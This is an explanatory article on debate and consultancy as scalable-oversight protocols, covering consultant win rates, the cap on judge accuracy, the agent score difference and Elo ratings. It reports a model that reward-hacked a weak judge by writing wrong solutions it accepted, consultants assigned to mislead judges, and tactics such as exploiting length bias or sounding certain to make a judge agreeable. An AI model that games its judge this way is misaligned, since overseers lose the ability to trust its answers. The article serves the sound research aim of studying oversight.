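# Measuring the skill of consultant models in debate and consultancy

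## What are debate and consultancy, and why measure a consultant's skill?

Debate and consultancy are procedures for checking the answers of an AI model that knows more than whoever is checking them. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is correct. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one model, the consultant, which argues for a single answer that may be right or wrong. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, to see how well the judge does when nobody contradicts the consultant.

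Debate and consultancy come from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisors can neither do nor check unaided. Much of today's training relies on human judgment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. This works while the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the case where the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a human to spot, so raters reward any answer that looks right.

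Weaker AI supervisors have the same problem, and researchers can observe it in mathematics, where an answer key exists. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve problems with a smaller, frozen model as its judge. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When a critic argued against each solution before the judge voted, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer. The critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's bias toward long text until the researchers capped the length of the critiques.

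Debate was originally proposed as a game in which two agents each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human picks the winner, and each agent tries only to win. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent trained to win should learn to tell the truth, since its opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold for some kinds of question and fail for others.

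### One question under both protocols

Testing this requires questions that the speakers can answer and the judge cannot, plus an answer key for scoring the judge. Much of the work on debate and consultancy takes its questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading-comprehension dataset built from long English texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions on passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Its hard subset contains 3,360 questions that most people got wrong when they had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search the text. People who read the whole text answered 89.1% of that subset correctly.

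Experimenters turn this into a test of oversight by hiding the story from the judge. The speakers read the whole story, while the judge sees only the question, two of the four answer options (the correct one and the most tempting wrong one), the speakers' arguments, and short quotations that software has matched against the text. The judge therefore lacks access to the facts, which is only one way a person might fall short of a future AI system. A gap in reasoning ability could affect the results differently.

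*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline and includes transcripts of the same question under both debate and consultancy, with people in all the roles. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. Answer A, the correct one, is that he wanted to use them as a scapegoat for his own plans. Answer B is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. The debate ran as follows.

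1. The judge read the question and gave each answer a probability of 50%.
2. Both debaters wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's. Each speech could run to 750 characters, up to 250 of them quotation. Debater A cited the arrest of two Cuban agents, who complained that a fat little Russian had framed them. Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B.
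3. The judge put questions to both sides, and the debaters replied in turn. A objected that B had shown only that the sale took place. The judge swung to 60% for A.
4. A quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, lifted from the Cubans, in a stolen car. B did not contest it. The judge ended the debate at 99% for A.

In the consultancy, a different session on the same question, the judge saw the same two answers but heard only one consultant, who was assigned to defend B. A consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, so that each round contains the same amount of argument. The consultant kept returning to the line about a disturbance close to the United States. The judge was suspicious and asked what a dishonest speaker would cite in favour of A. The consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest and called it a tough sell. By then the judge had read that Pashkov pocketed the invoice,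 but the line about the stolen car never came up. After eleven speeches the judge voted for B at 60%, remarking that evidence might still be hidden. Michael and colleagues picked this example by hand, so it shows how a consultancy can go wrong but not how often this happens.

Later experiments used language models as the speakers and fixed the length in advance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds and limited every transcript to 900 words. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) gave each speaker two speeches and did not let the judge ask questions.

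They also named the basic version single consultancy, to distinguish it from two new variants. Ensembled consultancy runs two single consultancies on a question, one for each answer, and averages the judge's probabilities. Double consultancy shows the judge the speeches for both answers side by side, though neither consultant has seen the other's. There is also open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses or produces the answer it defends.

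### Why the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time

In single consultancy, the experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. They do this partly so that a judge can't score well just by believing the consultant. If the consultant always defended the right answer, a judge who always believed it would score 100%. With an even split, that judge scores 50%, the same as guessing. Debate has the same 50% baseline because one of the two debaters always defends the wrong answer, so the two protocols can be compared.

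The other reason is that consultancy is meant to stand in for RLHF. In both cases, a non-expert deals with a single expert whose word they cannot trust. Nobody instructs a model to lie during RLHF, but if the raters cannot tell true from false, training can reward persuasive errors as well as persuasive truths. Flattering a user's existing opinions is an early, documented form of this. Consultancy creates the problem deliberately by ordering the speaker to defend a falsehood as hard as it would defend the truth, which is why Michael and colleagues called it a worst-case variant of RLHF. Consultancy also resembles an everyday situation. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something with the same structure.

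Assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time is still a worst case, and a real model may be right far more often. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat consultancy on every task tried, but warned that the even split probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) similarly argues that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse can artificially weaken the baseline, so that part of debate's lead comes from the assignment rather than from having an opponent. It uses open consultancy instead, where the model chooses which answer to defend. The objection seems right, but it bears more on how large debate's advantage is in practice than on what happens to a judge when a capable speaker sets out to mislead.

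### The first results

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University for their 2023 experiment, 12 of them undergraduates from its debate team. All the judges were human, and the speakers were either human or GPT-4, then a leading model.

| Speakers and protocol | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
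| AI debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

With human speakers, debate beat consultancy by ten points, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. The researchers found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, much as in the Pashkov case.

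When GPT-4 was the speaker, there was no detectable difference between debate and consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because clumsy lies were easy to spot, while judges could never fully rule out that an honest speaker was lying.

Michael and colleagues infer a trend from the table. When the speaker changes from a weak one (GPT-4) to a strong one (a trained human debater), judge accuracy rises from 78% to 84% in debate and falls from 80% to 74% in consultancy. If this pattern were general, better speakers would make debate safer and consultancy more dangerous. But the evidence here is thin, because there are only two points per protocol and neither AI result differs significantly from the human ones. GPT-4 also differed from the debaters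 in ways other than skill. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round, and its honesty training may have made it worse at lying. A real test needs many speakers with a range of skill, and a way to measure that skill.

The AI results in the table come from a 2023 model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges with a far more capable speaker, Claude Opus 4.5, on little-known developments in science and technology, with no hidden text. Reading a debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate's advantage over consultancy, seen earlier with human speakers, has therefore reappeared with AI speakers, although results were mixed when weaker AI models were the judges.

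### Accuracy in self-play, skill in cross-play

Researchers measure skill to find out whether judges become more or less accurate as the arguing model gets better at winning. Training on a judge's verdicts makes a model better at winning, whatever else it does, so if accuracy falls as skill increases, each round of training makes the supervision worse. If accuracy rises instead, there is some reason to expect the protocol to keep working with stronger models than anyone can test today.

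Researchers usually plot the judge's accuracy against the strength of the speakers, as Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Bowman's slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, report an early result. Judge accuracy rose from 73% to 78% as debaters built on Claude 2 gained about 100 points of Elo rating, a measure of skill that researchers fit to match results.

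The two axes need different matches. For accuracy, Khan and colleagues use self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself, because unequal opponents would distort the measurement. If a strong debater beats a weak one whichever answer it defends, and every question is run twice with the sides swapped, the judge is right exactly half the time, only because of the mismatch. Two copies of one model are equally capable, so the main difference between them is that only one is defending the correct answer. Irving and colleagues also used self-play in their original proposal for training debaters.

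But self-play cannot show how good a model is, because one copy wins and the other loses, so every model wins half of its matches against itself. Measuring skill requires cross-play, meaning matches between different models or between checkpoints (saved copies of one model from different stages of training). Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among their debaters and swapped the sides in each pairing, because some answers are easier to defend than others. Arnesen and colleagues had every checkpoint debate every other. Both teams could score these matches without an answer key, by counting whom the judge believed. Developers can therefore measure skill, and train for it, on questions whose answers nobody knows, but they can check accuracy only where a key exists.

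Consultancy complicates this because there is no opponent. Experimenters compute accuracy by running the same consultant on both answers and averaging, but this average doesn't measure the consultant's skill. The most persuasive consultant possible, whom the judge always believes, produces an accuracy of 50% because it argues for the true answer half the time. The least persuasive, whom the judge never believes, also produces 50% because the judge rejects every true answer along with every false one. Plotting accuracy against skill therefore requires a separate measure of skill. Cross-play cannot provide one in single consultancy, where two consultants never meet. Khan and colleagues and Arnesen and colleagues both used the consultant's win rate, the share of cases in which the judge sides with it.

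## What does a single consultant's win rate measure?

A consultant's win rate averages its results on two different tasks. In half of its sessions, the consultant defends the correct answer, and a win means the judge has learned something true. In the other half, it defends the wrong answer, and a win means it has misled the judge.

Let c be the chance that the judge sides with the consultant when it defends the correct answer, and let i be the chance that the judge sides with it when it defends the incorrect one. With an even split between the two assignments, the win rate W is

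W = (c + i) / 2

The judge is right if it accepts a correct answer, which happens with chance c, or rejects a wrong one, which happens with chance 1 − i. Judge accuracy A is therefore

A = (c + 1 − i) / 2

Both formulas follow from the definitions in Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. Both teams weight the two assignments equally, and Arnesen et al. count a win whenever the judge gives the consultant's answer a probability above 50%.

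The win-rate formula is a special case of one that statisticians use for any imperfect judge. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) start from the share of answers that a judge approves, which equals c times the proportion of answers that are correct plus i times the proportion that are wrong. If both proportions are one half, this share is W. They also point out that a judge that approves everything has an approval rate of 100% however many of the answers are correct.

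The formulas fit data from both AI consultancy and human lie detection. In the GPT-4 consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, c was 0.74 and i was 0.13, which gives a win rate of about 44% and the reported accuracy of about 80%. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* summarises a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo of more than 200 studies, in which people correctly classified 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. With c = 0.61 and i = 0.53, people should judge 57% of statements true and be right 54% of the time, which matches the averages in the meta-analysis.

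### The cap on judge accuracy

A very high win rate is incompatible with an accurate judge. Solving the two formulas for c and i gives

c = A + W − 1/2

i = W − A + 1/2

Since c cannot exceed 1, A cannot exceed 1/2 + (1 − W). Since i cannot fall below 0, A cannot exceed 1/2 + W. Both limits hold at once, so

A ≤ 1/2 + min(W, 1 − W)

If a consultant wins 90 out of 100 sessions but defended the correct answer in only 50 sessions, at least 40 of its wins were for wrong answers. The judge was therefore right in at most 60 sessions. If the consultant wins all 100, the judge's accuracy is exactly 50%.

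| c | i | Win rate W | Judge accuracy A | Highest accuracy possible at this win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 90% | 55% | 60% |

Two of these consultants have a win rate of 50%. One wins 70% of the time when defending the truth and 30% when defending a falsehood, so its judge is right 70% of the time. The other wins half the time whatever it defends, so its judge is no more accurate than chance. A win rate near 50% is therefore almost no guide to the judge's accuracy, but a win rate near 0% or 100% limits accuracy to a narrow range around 50%. For a win rate W, accuracy must lie between 1/2 − min(W, 1 − W) and 1/2 + min(W, 1 − W), so at a win rate of 90% it must lie between 40% and 60%.

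Accuracy can rise with the win rate despite the cap. If a consultant goes from c = 0.6 and i = 0.5 to c = 0.9 and i = 0.7, its win rate climbs from 55% to 80% and accuracy climbs from 55% to 60%. Accuracy rises as long as training adds more to c than to i. Once c reaches 1, the win rate can only increase if the consultant wins more often with wrong answers, which lowers accuracy.

This affects how to read a plot of accuracy against win rate. Where Khan and colleagues found a significant trend for consultants, they added a data point at a 100% win rate and 50% accuracy when drawing the line of best fit. Including the point is defensible because the algebra guarantees it, but it is not an observation, and it pulls the right-hand end of the line down. The cap also affected the experiment itself. Arnesen and colleagues note that the judge agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the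 time, which alone keeps accuracy below 60%.

The cap reflects real mistakes by a judge that accepts 90% of what it hears from a consultant that is wrong half the time. But its value depends on that even split between right and wrong, and would be different for a consultant that was usually right.

### Why self-play debate has no cap

When two copies of a model debate each other, the copy defending the wrong answer wins exactly when the copy defending the correct answer loses, so i = 1 − c. The formulas then give W = 1/2 and A = c. At a win rate of 50%, accuracy can be as high as 100%.

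A debater can beat 90% of its opponents in cross-play without limiting the judge's accuracy in self-play. Accuracy would be capped again if researchers also measured it in uneven matches. If a debater beat a weak opponent 90% of the time, averaged over both sides of each question, the judge could be right in at most 60% of those debates.

Single consultancy has no counterpart to self-play, because the same verdicts supply both the win rate and the accuracy. A plot of accuracy against win rate therefore compares two separate measurements for debate, but for single consultancy the win rate already limits what the accuracy can be. If the consultancy curve falls while the debate curve rises, the difference can't be attributed entirely to the missing opponent.

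The lack of a cap doesn't guarantee good results either. If falsehoods were easier to defend than truths on some set of questions, c would be below one half and self-play accuracy would be worse than chance.

### Persuasive skill and an agreeable judge

A consultant can win often because it argues well or because its judge tends to agree with whoever is speaking. The win rate does not separate these two causes.

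Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, can also describe how a judge evaluates a consultant's case. Suppose the judge forms an impression of how strong each case is and accepts every case above some threshold. Suppose also that its impressions of cases for correct answers follow a bell curve, and its impressions of cases for wrong answers follow another of the same width with a somewhat lower centre. The distance between the two centres is the judge's sensitivity, or how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. The threshold is its criterion, or how strong a case must seem to convince it.

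With c = 0.7 and i = 0.3, the centres of the curves are about 1.05 standard deviations apart. If the curves stay fixed and the judge's threshold drops until the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, the judge will also accept about 59% of wrong ones. With the consultant's arguments unchanged, the win rate rises from 50% to 75% and accuracy falls from 70% to 65%.

Language-model judges differ considerably in where they set this threshold. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback on students' programs and found that most accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a consultant argued for the correct answer half the time, a judge with exactly those rates would give it a win rate of about 86% and be right about 60% of the time.

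Judges can also be too suspicious. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five models to audit restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of the checks that the recommending model had supposedly made. The models caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. A speaker facing that model would seem, from its win rate, to have lost most of its skill, but the drop would come from the judge's reaction to a longer list of claimed checks.

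Comparing win rates from different judges is therefore unsafe. Using the same judge and questions for every consultant removes only part of the problem. A fixed bias then affects all consultants, but a consultant can still learn to lower the judge's threshold, for instance by sounding certain, instead of learning to present better evidence. Elasky and colleagues saw something similar without any training. In their code and logic tasks, letting a model defend its own answer made the judge more likely to agree, whether the answer was right or wrong. When c and i rise by the same amount, the win rate rises but accuracy doesn't change.

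### What a 50% cutoff throws away

Many judges report a probability, which experimenters turn into a verdict by checking whether it is above 50%. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge that believes a truthful speaker with probability 0.8 and a lying speaker with probability 0.6. Both sessions count as wins for the speaker. If every question went this way, the win rate would be 100% and accuracy would be 50%, the same as if the judge could not tell the two speakers apart.

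Averaging the judge's probabilities instead of applying the cutoff gives a different result. The judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 when the consultant is truthful and 0.4 when it is lying, for an average of 0.6. The cutoff can also exaggerate how well a judge does. A judge that always gave the consultant's answer 0.51 when the consultant was truthful and 0.49 when it was lying would score 100% for accuracy, despite being barely more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one. And if many of a judge's probabilities are close to 50%, a slight change in how convincing the consultant sounds can change the win rate a lot.

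Ensembled consultancy recovers some of the lost information. In the example, the average of 0.6 makes the combined verdict correct. With the same consultants and the same judge, Arnesen and colleagues measured 72% accuracy for ensembled consultancy and 68% for single consultancy. The cap does not apply to the ensembled figure, because averaging the judge's two probabilities gives a single verdict, which can favor only one answer.

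Keeping the probabilities is worthwhile only if they are informative. Arnesen and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo's confidence estimates were too extreme, so they first trained it on human judgments. Khan and colleagues found that the same model sometimes gave a verdict with more than 98% confidence, then reversed it when they swapped the order of the two answers. Averaging such a judge's probabilities adds little to counting its verdicts.

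### Scoring the gap between truth and falsehood

Instead of adding a consultant's successes together, one can subtract them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose the *agent score difference*, which is the score a speaker earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one. Write p for the judge's probability for the true answer after hearing a case for it, and q for the judge's probability for the false answer after hearing a case for that. The two numbers come from separate sessions and need not add up to 1. In its logarithmic form the measure is

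agent score difference = log p − log q

For p = 0.8 and q = 0.6 this is about 0.29. Logarithms become infinite when a probability reaches zero, so for their experiments the researchers used a second form built on the Brier score, which penalises squared errors:

agent score difference = −[(p − 1)² + q²] + [p² + (q − 1)²]

Multiplied out, the squares cancel and leave 2(p − q), which is simply twice the gap in confidence. In the example it is 0.4.

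The measure rests on the premise that training pushes a model toward whatever earns a higher score. If true and false answers convince the judge equally well, training won't push the model toward the truth. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately useless protocol in which a model picks its own answer and the judge always accepts it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so judge accuracy under this protocol would also be over 90%. But the model would have scored just as well with wrong answers, so the agent score difference is zero.

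In the binary case, where the judge simply accepts or rejects, the average of p is c and the average of q is i. The gap c − i has an exact relation to accuracy under an even split:

A = 1/2 + (c − i) / 2

The four consultants in the table above have gaps of 0.4, 0, 0.2 and 0.1, and accuracies of 70%, 50%, 60% and 55%. In the Brier form, accuracy is one half plus a quarter of the agent score difference.

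Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that their measure is equivalent to judge accuracy in simultaneous debate but not in consultancy, so earlier comparisons of the two protocols by accuracy were incorrect. This is true of the logarithmic form but seems too strong in general, because the Brier form ranks protocols exactly as accuracy does when experimenters assign the answers evenly and the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts. The Brier form also has the same cap, since a consultant that always wins has a gap of zero. The measure's advantages are that it takes the judge's confidence into account and does not depend on how often the consultant is right.

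The choice between the plain difference and the logarithmic difference also matters. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 have the same plain difference as confidences of 0.4 and 0.2, but the logarithmic difference is 0.25 for the first pair and 0.69 for the second. To measure the incentive to tell the truth, it makes sense to use the form that matches the training reward. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded their consultant with the judge's plain confidence, so p − q equals the extra reward that consultant received for telling the truth.

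Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Halving their scores gives the average confidence gap.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| Judge alone, no arguments | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.23 | 0.61 |
| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.18 |

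The consultants who talked with the judge scored highly on persuasion overall, so they were convincing on both sides, much like the consultant with c = 0.95 and i = 0.85. The researchers suspect that the conversation itself made the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but the consultants also had a different prompt from the speakers who gave a single argument, and the study used only one judge model. All the scores also rest on the assumption that a model that lies because a prompt tells it to is a fair stand-in for one that lies for its own reasons.

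### Which measures need an answer key?

A consultant's win rate, like a debater's results in cross-play, can be calculated from the judge's verdicts alone, whereas accuracy, c, i and the agent score difference all require an answer key.

Even without an answer key, a developer can use the win rate to put an upper limit on the judge's accuracy. If a consultant wins 90% of its sessions on questions nobody can answer, and half the sessions defend each option, the judge is right at most 60% of the time. Comparing the two sessions on each question can tighten the limit. A judge that accepts both answers to a question, or rejects both, is right in exactly one of the two sessions, so it can beat chance only on questions where it accepts one answer and rejects the other. If those make up a share d of all questions, accuracy is at most 1/2 + d/2. For example, if the judge accepts both answers on half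 the questions and neither on the rest, the win rate is 50%, d is zero, and accuracy is exactly 50%.

These are only upper limits, so they can't show that a judge is doing well. In the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, approval rose while accuracy fell. They tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and treated a fall in it as the sign that the model was exploiting the judge. Under an even split, that correlation equals (c − i) divided by 2√(W(1 − W)), so calculating it requires labels, just as calculating accuracy does. A developer without labels would have seen only the rising approval, and could not have told at which checkpoint to stop.

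A partial remedy is to label a sample. Lee and colleagues use labelled examples to estimate how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers, then use those estimates to correct the judge's approval rate on a much larger unlabelled set. In one of their calculations, about 200 labelled examples were enough to estimate the true share of correct answers with an interval less than ten percentage points wide. In single consultancy, the experimenters already know that share because they set it at one half, but they still need to estimate c and i directly from the labelled sample. An even split helps because, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) observe in *Confirmation bias*, it gives an experiment equal statistical power for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong.

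However, the estimates go out of date. Jain and colleagues correct for biased judges by assuming that each judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rates whichever model produced them, which they call a strong assumption. It is hard to defend for a consultant in training, because the training is meant to change how often the judge accepts an answer. Each new checkpoint therefore needs its own labelled test. Even a new estimate applies to questions without an answer key only if the consultant misleads the judge about as often on those as on questions people can check.

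## How can two consultants be compared head to head?

A consultant's win rate measures how often the judge believed it but not how strongly, so it cannot separate two consultants who both win nearly all their sessions. The experimenter can separate them with a direct match, in which consultants X and Y defend opposite answers to the same question.

1. X writes speeches for answer 1 and Y writes speeches for answer 2, without seeing each other's work. The judge gives each answer a probability.
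2. X and Y swap sides and write new speeches, and the judge gives its probabilities again.
3. The experimenter averages the two probabilities that the judge gave to X's answer. X wins the match if the average is above 50%, and Y wins if it is below.

Arnesen and colleagues scored their debaters this way. They note that consultants could also play such matches, under ensembled or double consultancy. They kept the lone win rate for consultants because they had trained them to persuade the judge on their own. Khan and colleagues also used the lone win rate, so neither group rated consultants head to head. The consultant scores in the examples below are invented unless a study is named, and the evidence on how well ratings work comes from debaters, chatbots and chess programs.

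The swap matters because some answers are easier to defend than others. Suppose X and Y are equally persuasive, but the story contains much better evidence for answer 1, so the judge gives 0.8 to whoever defends it. If X defends answer 1 in a single game, it wins by 0.8 to 0.2. After the swap X gets 0.2, so both consultants average 0.5 and the match is a draw. Assigning sides at random would also be fair over many questions, but it would leave a lot of noise in each result.

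Khan and colleagues count verdicts instead of averaging the judge's confidence. If the judge's confidence in X's answer is 0.9 when X argues one side of a question and 0.3 when it argues the other, X averages 0.6 and wins the match under the NYU rule. Counting verdicts gives X one win and one loss, so the match is a draw. They also had the judge read each transcript twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, to guard against judges who favour a position on the page.

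### Ensembled consultancy compares two separate scores

In ensembled consultancy the judge hears X and Y in separate sessions. Let x₁ be the judge's probability for answer 1 after hearing X defend it, and let y₂ be its probability for answer 2 after hearing Y defend that. Y's session implies a probability of 1 − y₂ for answer 1, so the average for answer 1 is

(x₁ + 1 − y₂) / 2 = 1/2 + (x₁ − y₂) / 2

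X wins this game exactly when x₁ is greater than y₂. After the swap, X's result is 1/2 + (x₂ − y₁) / 2. Write x̄ for the average of x₁ and x₂, and ȳ for the average of y₁ and y₂. Over both games,

X's match score = 1/2 + (x̄ − ȳ) / 2

The match therefore reduces to comparing two scores that the consultants earned alone, and it requires no extra sessions. With 20 consultants, 40 solo sessions per question supply the results of all 190 possible pairings.

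Suppose the judge gives X a confidence of 0.9 whichever answer it defends, and gives Y 0.7. Both have a lone win rate of 100%, but X wins every match, 0.6 to 0.4. A consultant can also beat another that has a higher lone win rate. Suppose one consultant always gets 0.55, so its lone win rate is 100%, and a second gets 0.95 for four answers in five and 0.45 for the rest, so its rate is 80%. The second wins the match on every question where at least one of its two cases gets 0.95, because its average there is at least 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the first.

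If the judge's tendency to agree with whoever is speaking adds the same amount b to every confidence, it doesn't change the match score, because the score contains (x̄ + b) − (ȳ + b) and b cancels. Subtracting 0.3 from both confidences in the first example leaves 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y. Y's lone win rate falls from 100% to zero, but the match score stays at 0.6 to 0.4.

A bias cancels exactly only if it shifts every confidence by the same amount, which a real bias can't quite do because no probability can go above 1. A bias might instead multiply the judge's odds. Suppose an unbiased judge would give X 0.9 on one side and 0.4 on the other, and would give Y 0.6 on both. X wins by an average of 0.65 to 0.60. If agreement bias multiplies all the odds by eight, X's confidences become about 0.99 and 0.84, and Y's become 0.92. Y now wins narrowly because X's 0.9 had little room to rise. A bias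 also doesn't cancel if one of the consultants causes it. For example, if X makes the judge more agreeable by sounding certain, X keeps that advantage in the match.

### Double consultancy puts the speeches side by side

In double consultancy, the judge gives one verdict on both consultants' speeches. Because the judge can now weigh one case against the other, the verdict no longer splits into separate scores for X and Y.

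The Pashkov question shows why this might matter. A consultant defending the answer that Pashkov wanted to cause trouble can quote his remark about a disturbance close to the United States, which sounds convincing alone. A consultant defending the scapegoat answer can quote the line about the Cubans' invoice in the stolen car. A judge who sees both arguments can notice that the remark fits either answer, since Pashkov might well say it to men he meant to frame, while the planted invoice fits only the scapegoat answer. An opponent in a debate could point this out, but in double consultancy the judge has to notice it unaided.

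In the NYU experiment, judge accuracy was 72% under ensembled consultancy, 75% under double consultancy, and 77% under debate. Reading the cases together seems to help judges find the right answer, but these accuracy figures do not show that double consultancy ranks consultants better.

Ensembled consultancy and double consultancy may well rank consultants differently. Suppose consultant X makes sweeping claims with little support and earns 0.9 alone, while consultant Y quotes carefully and earns 0.7. When the judge hears both, X's claims may look thin beside Y's quotations, and Y could win. Ensembled consultancy measures how convincing a consultant is to a judge who hears nobody else, which is closer to the situation that single consultancy is meant to study. Double consultancy is closer to debate, since it measures how well a consultant's case holds up against another consultant's.

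Double consultancy also requires more judging. Comparing 20 consultants in all 190 pairings takes 380 readings per question, two for each pairing, compared with 40 solo sessions. The speeches can be reused across pairings because no consultant responds to another. The judge can no longer simply agree with the only speaker, but it can still favour the longer speech or the one it reads first.

### From match results to ratings

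Match results give a win rate for each pair. To place many consultants on one scale, researchers usually fit Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. If X has rating E_X and Y has rating E_Y, the expected win rate of X against Y is

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_Y − E_X) / 400))

Every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the stronger player |
|---|---|
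| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In Ansh Radhakrishnan's 2023 work, training Claude 2 to debate raised its rating by about 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 64% of debates against the starting model. A win rate of P corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P)).

Chess organisations adjust ratings after every game. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) points out that doing this for language models gives recent games more weight than older ones, so the ranking depends on the order of play. A saved checkpoint does not improve between matches, so it makes more sense to fit the ratings to all the results at once.

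Khan and colleagues did this by least squares. They set one debater, Claude 2.1 without any extra selection of arguments, as the zero point. An optimisation routine then adjusted the other ratings to minimise

the sum over all pairs of (predicted win rate − observed win rate)²

They used the bootstrap to estimate how far the ratings might be off by chance. They drew a new set of results at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and fitted the ratings again, doing this 1,000 times. The spread of the refitted ratings gives an interval for each rating.

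Chatbot leaderboards more often use the ratings that make the observed results most probable, which *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes as standard practice. The choice between this method and least squares matters mainly when one side wins far more often than the other. Least squares penalizes a prediction of 99% where the observed rate is 95% the same as a prediction of 54% where the observed rate is 50%. The leaderboard method penalizes the first error about 13 times as heavily as the second.

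Neither method works well when one consultant wins every match. In the example with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, X does so, and the formula puts it infinitely far ahead. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* adds a small penalty that keeps ratings finite. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the judge's confidence as a fraction of a win when ranking chatbots. With this approach, X's score of 0.6 gives a gap of about 70 points. That gap depends on how extreme the judge's probabilities are, so it is not on the same scale as a gap calculated from counted wins.

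### Choosing which matches to play

In a round-robin tournament, every player meets every other player. Arnesen and colleagues ran one with their training checkpoints. Khan and colleagues had 20 debaters, so a round-robin would have required 190 pairings, each on 291 questions with the sides swapped. They instead used a Swiss tournament, which starts from a rough seeding, pairs neighbours in the list who have not yet met, reorders the list by matches won, and repeats. Twenty players require five rounds, but they stopped after four because they judged that the ratings were already representative and that a fifth round would waste money. They therefore played 40 of the 190 pairings.

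A Swiss tournament concentrates on close contests, which settle the order. But most pairs never meet, so nobody can check whether the ratings predict those results. The seeding also affects who meets whom, and Khan and colleagues wrongly assumed that every debater built on GPT-4-Turbo would beat every one built on Claude. However, when Xu and colleagues ranked chatbots with a Swiss-style scheme, the ranking agreed with human preferences almost exactly as well as the one from a full round-robin.

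Khan and colleagues also recalculated their ratings with TrueSkill, a system that tracks the uncertainty in each player's skill and replaces Elo's logistic curve with a bell-curve model. The two sets correlated at 0.989 to 0.998, depending on the judge, and the ranking did not change, so the choice of formula hardly mattered. The comparison is a weak test of the ratings themselves, because TrueSkill shares Elo's central assumption that one number describes each player.

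### A worked example from the NYU debaters

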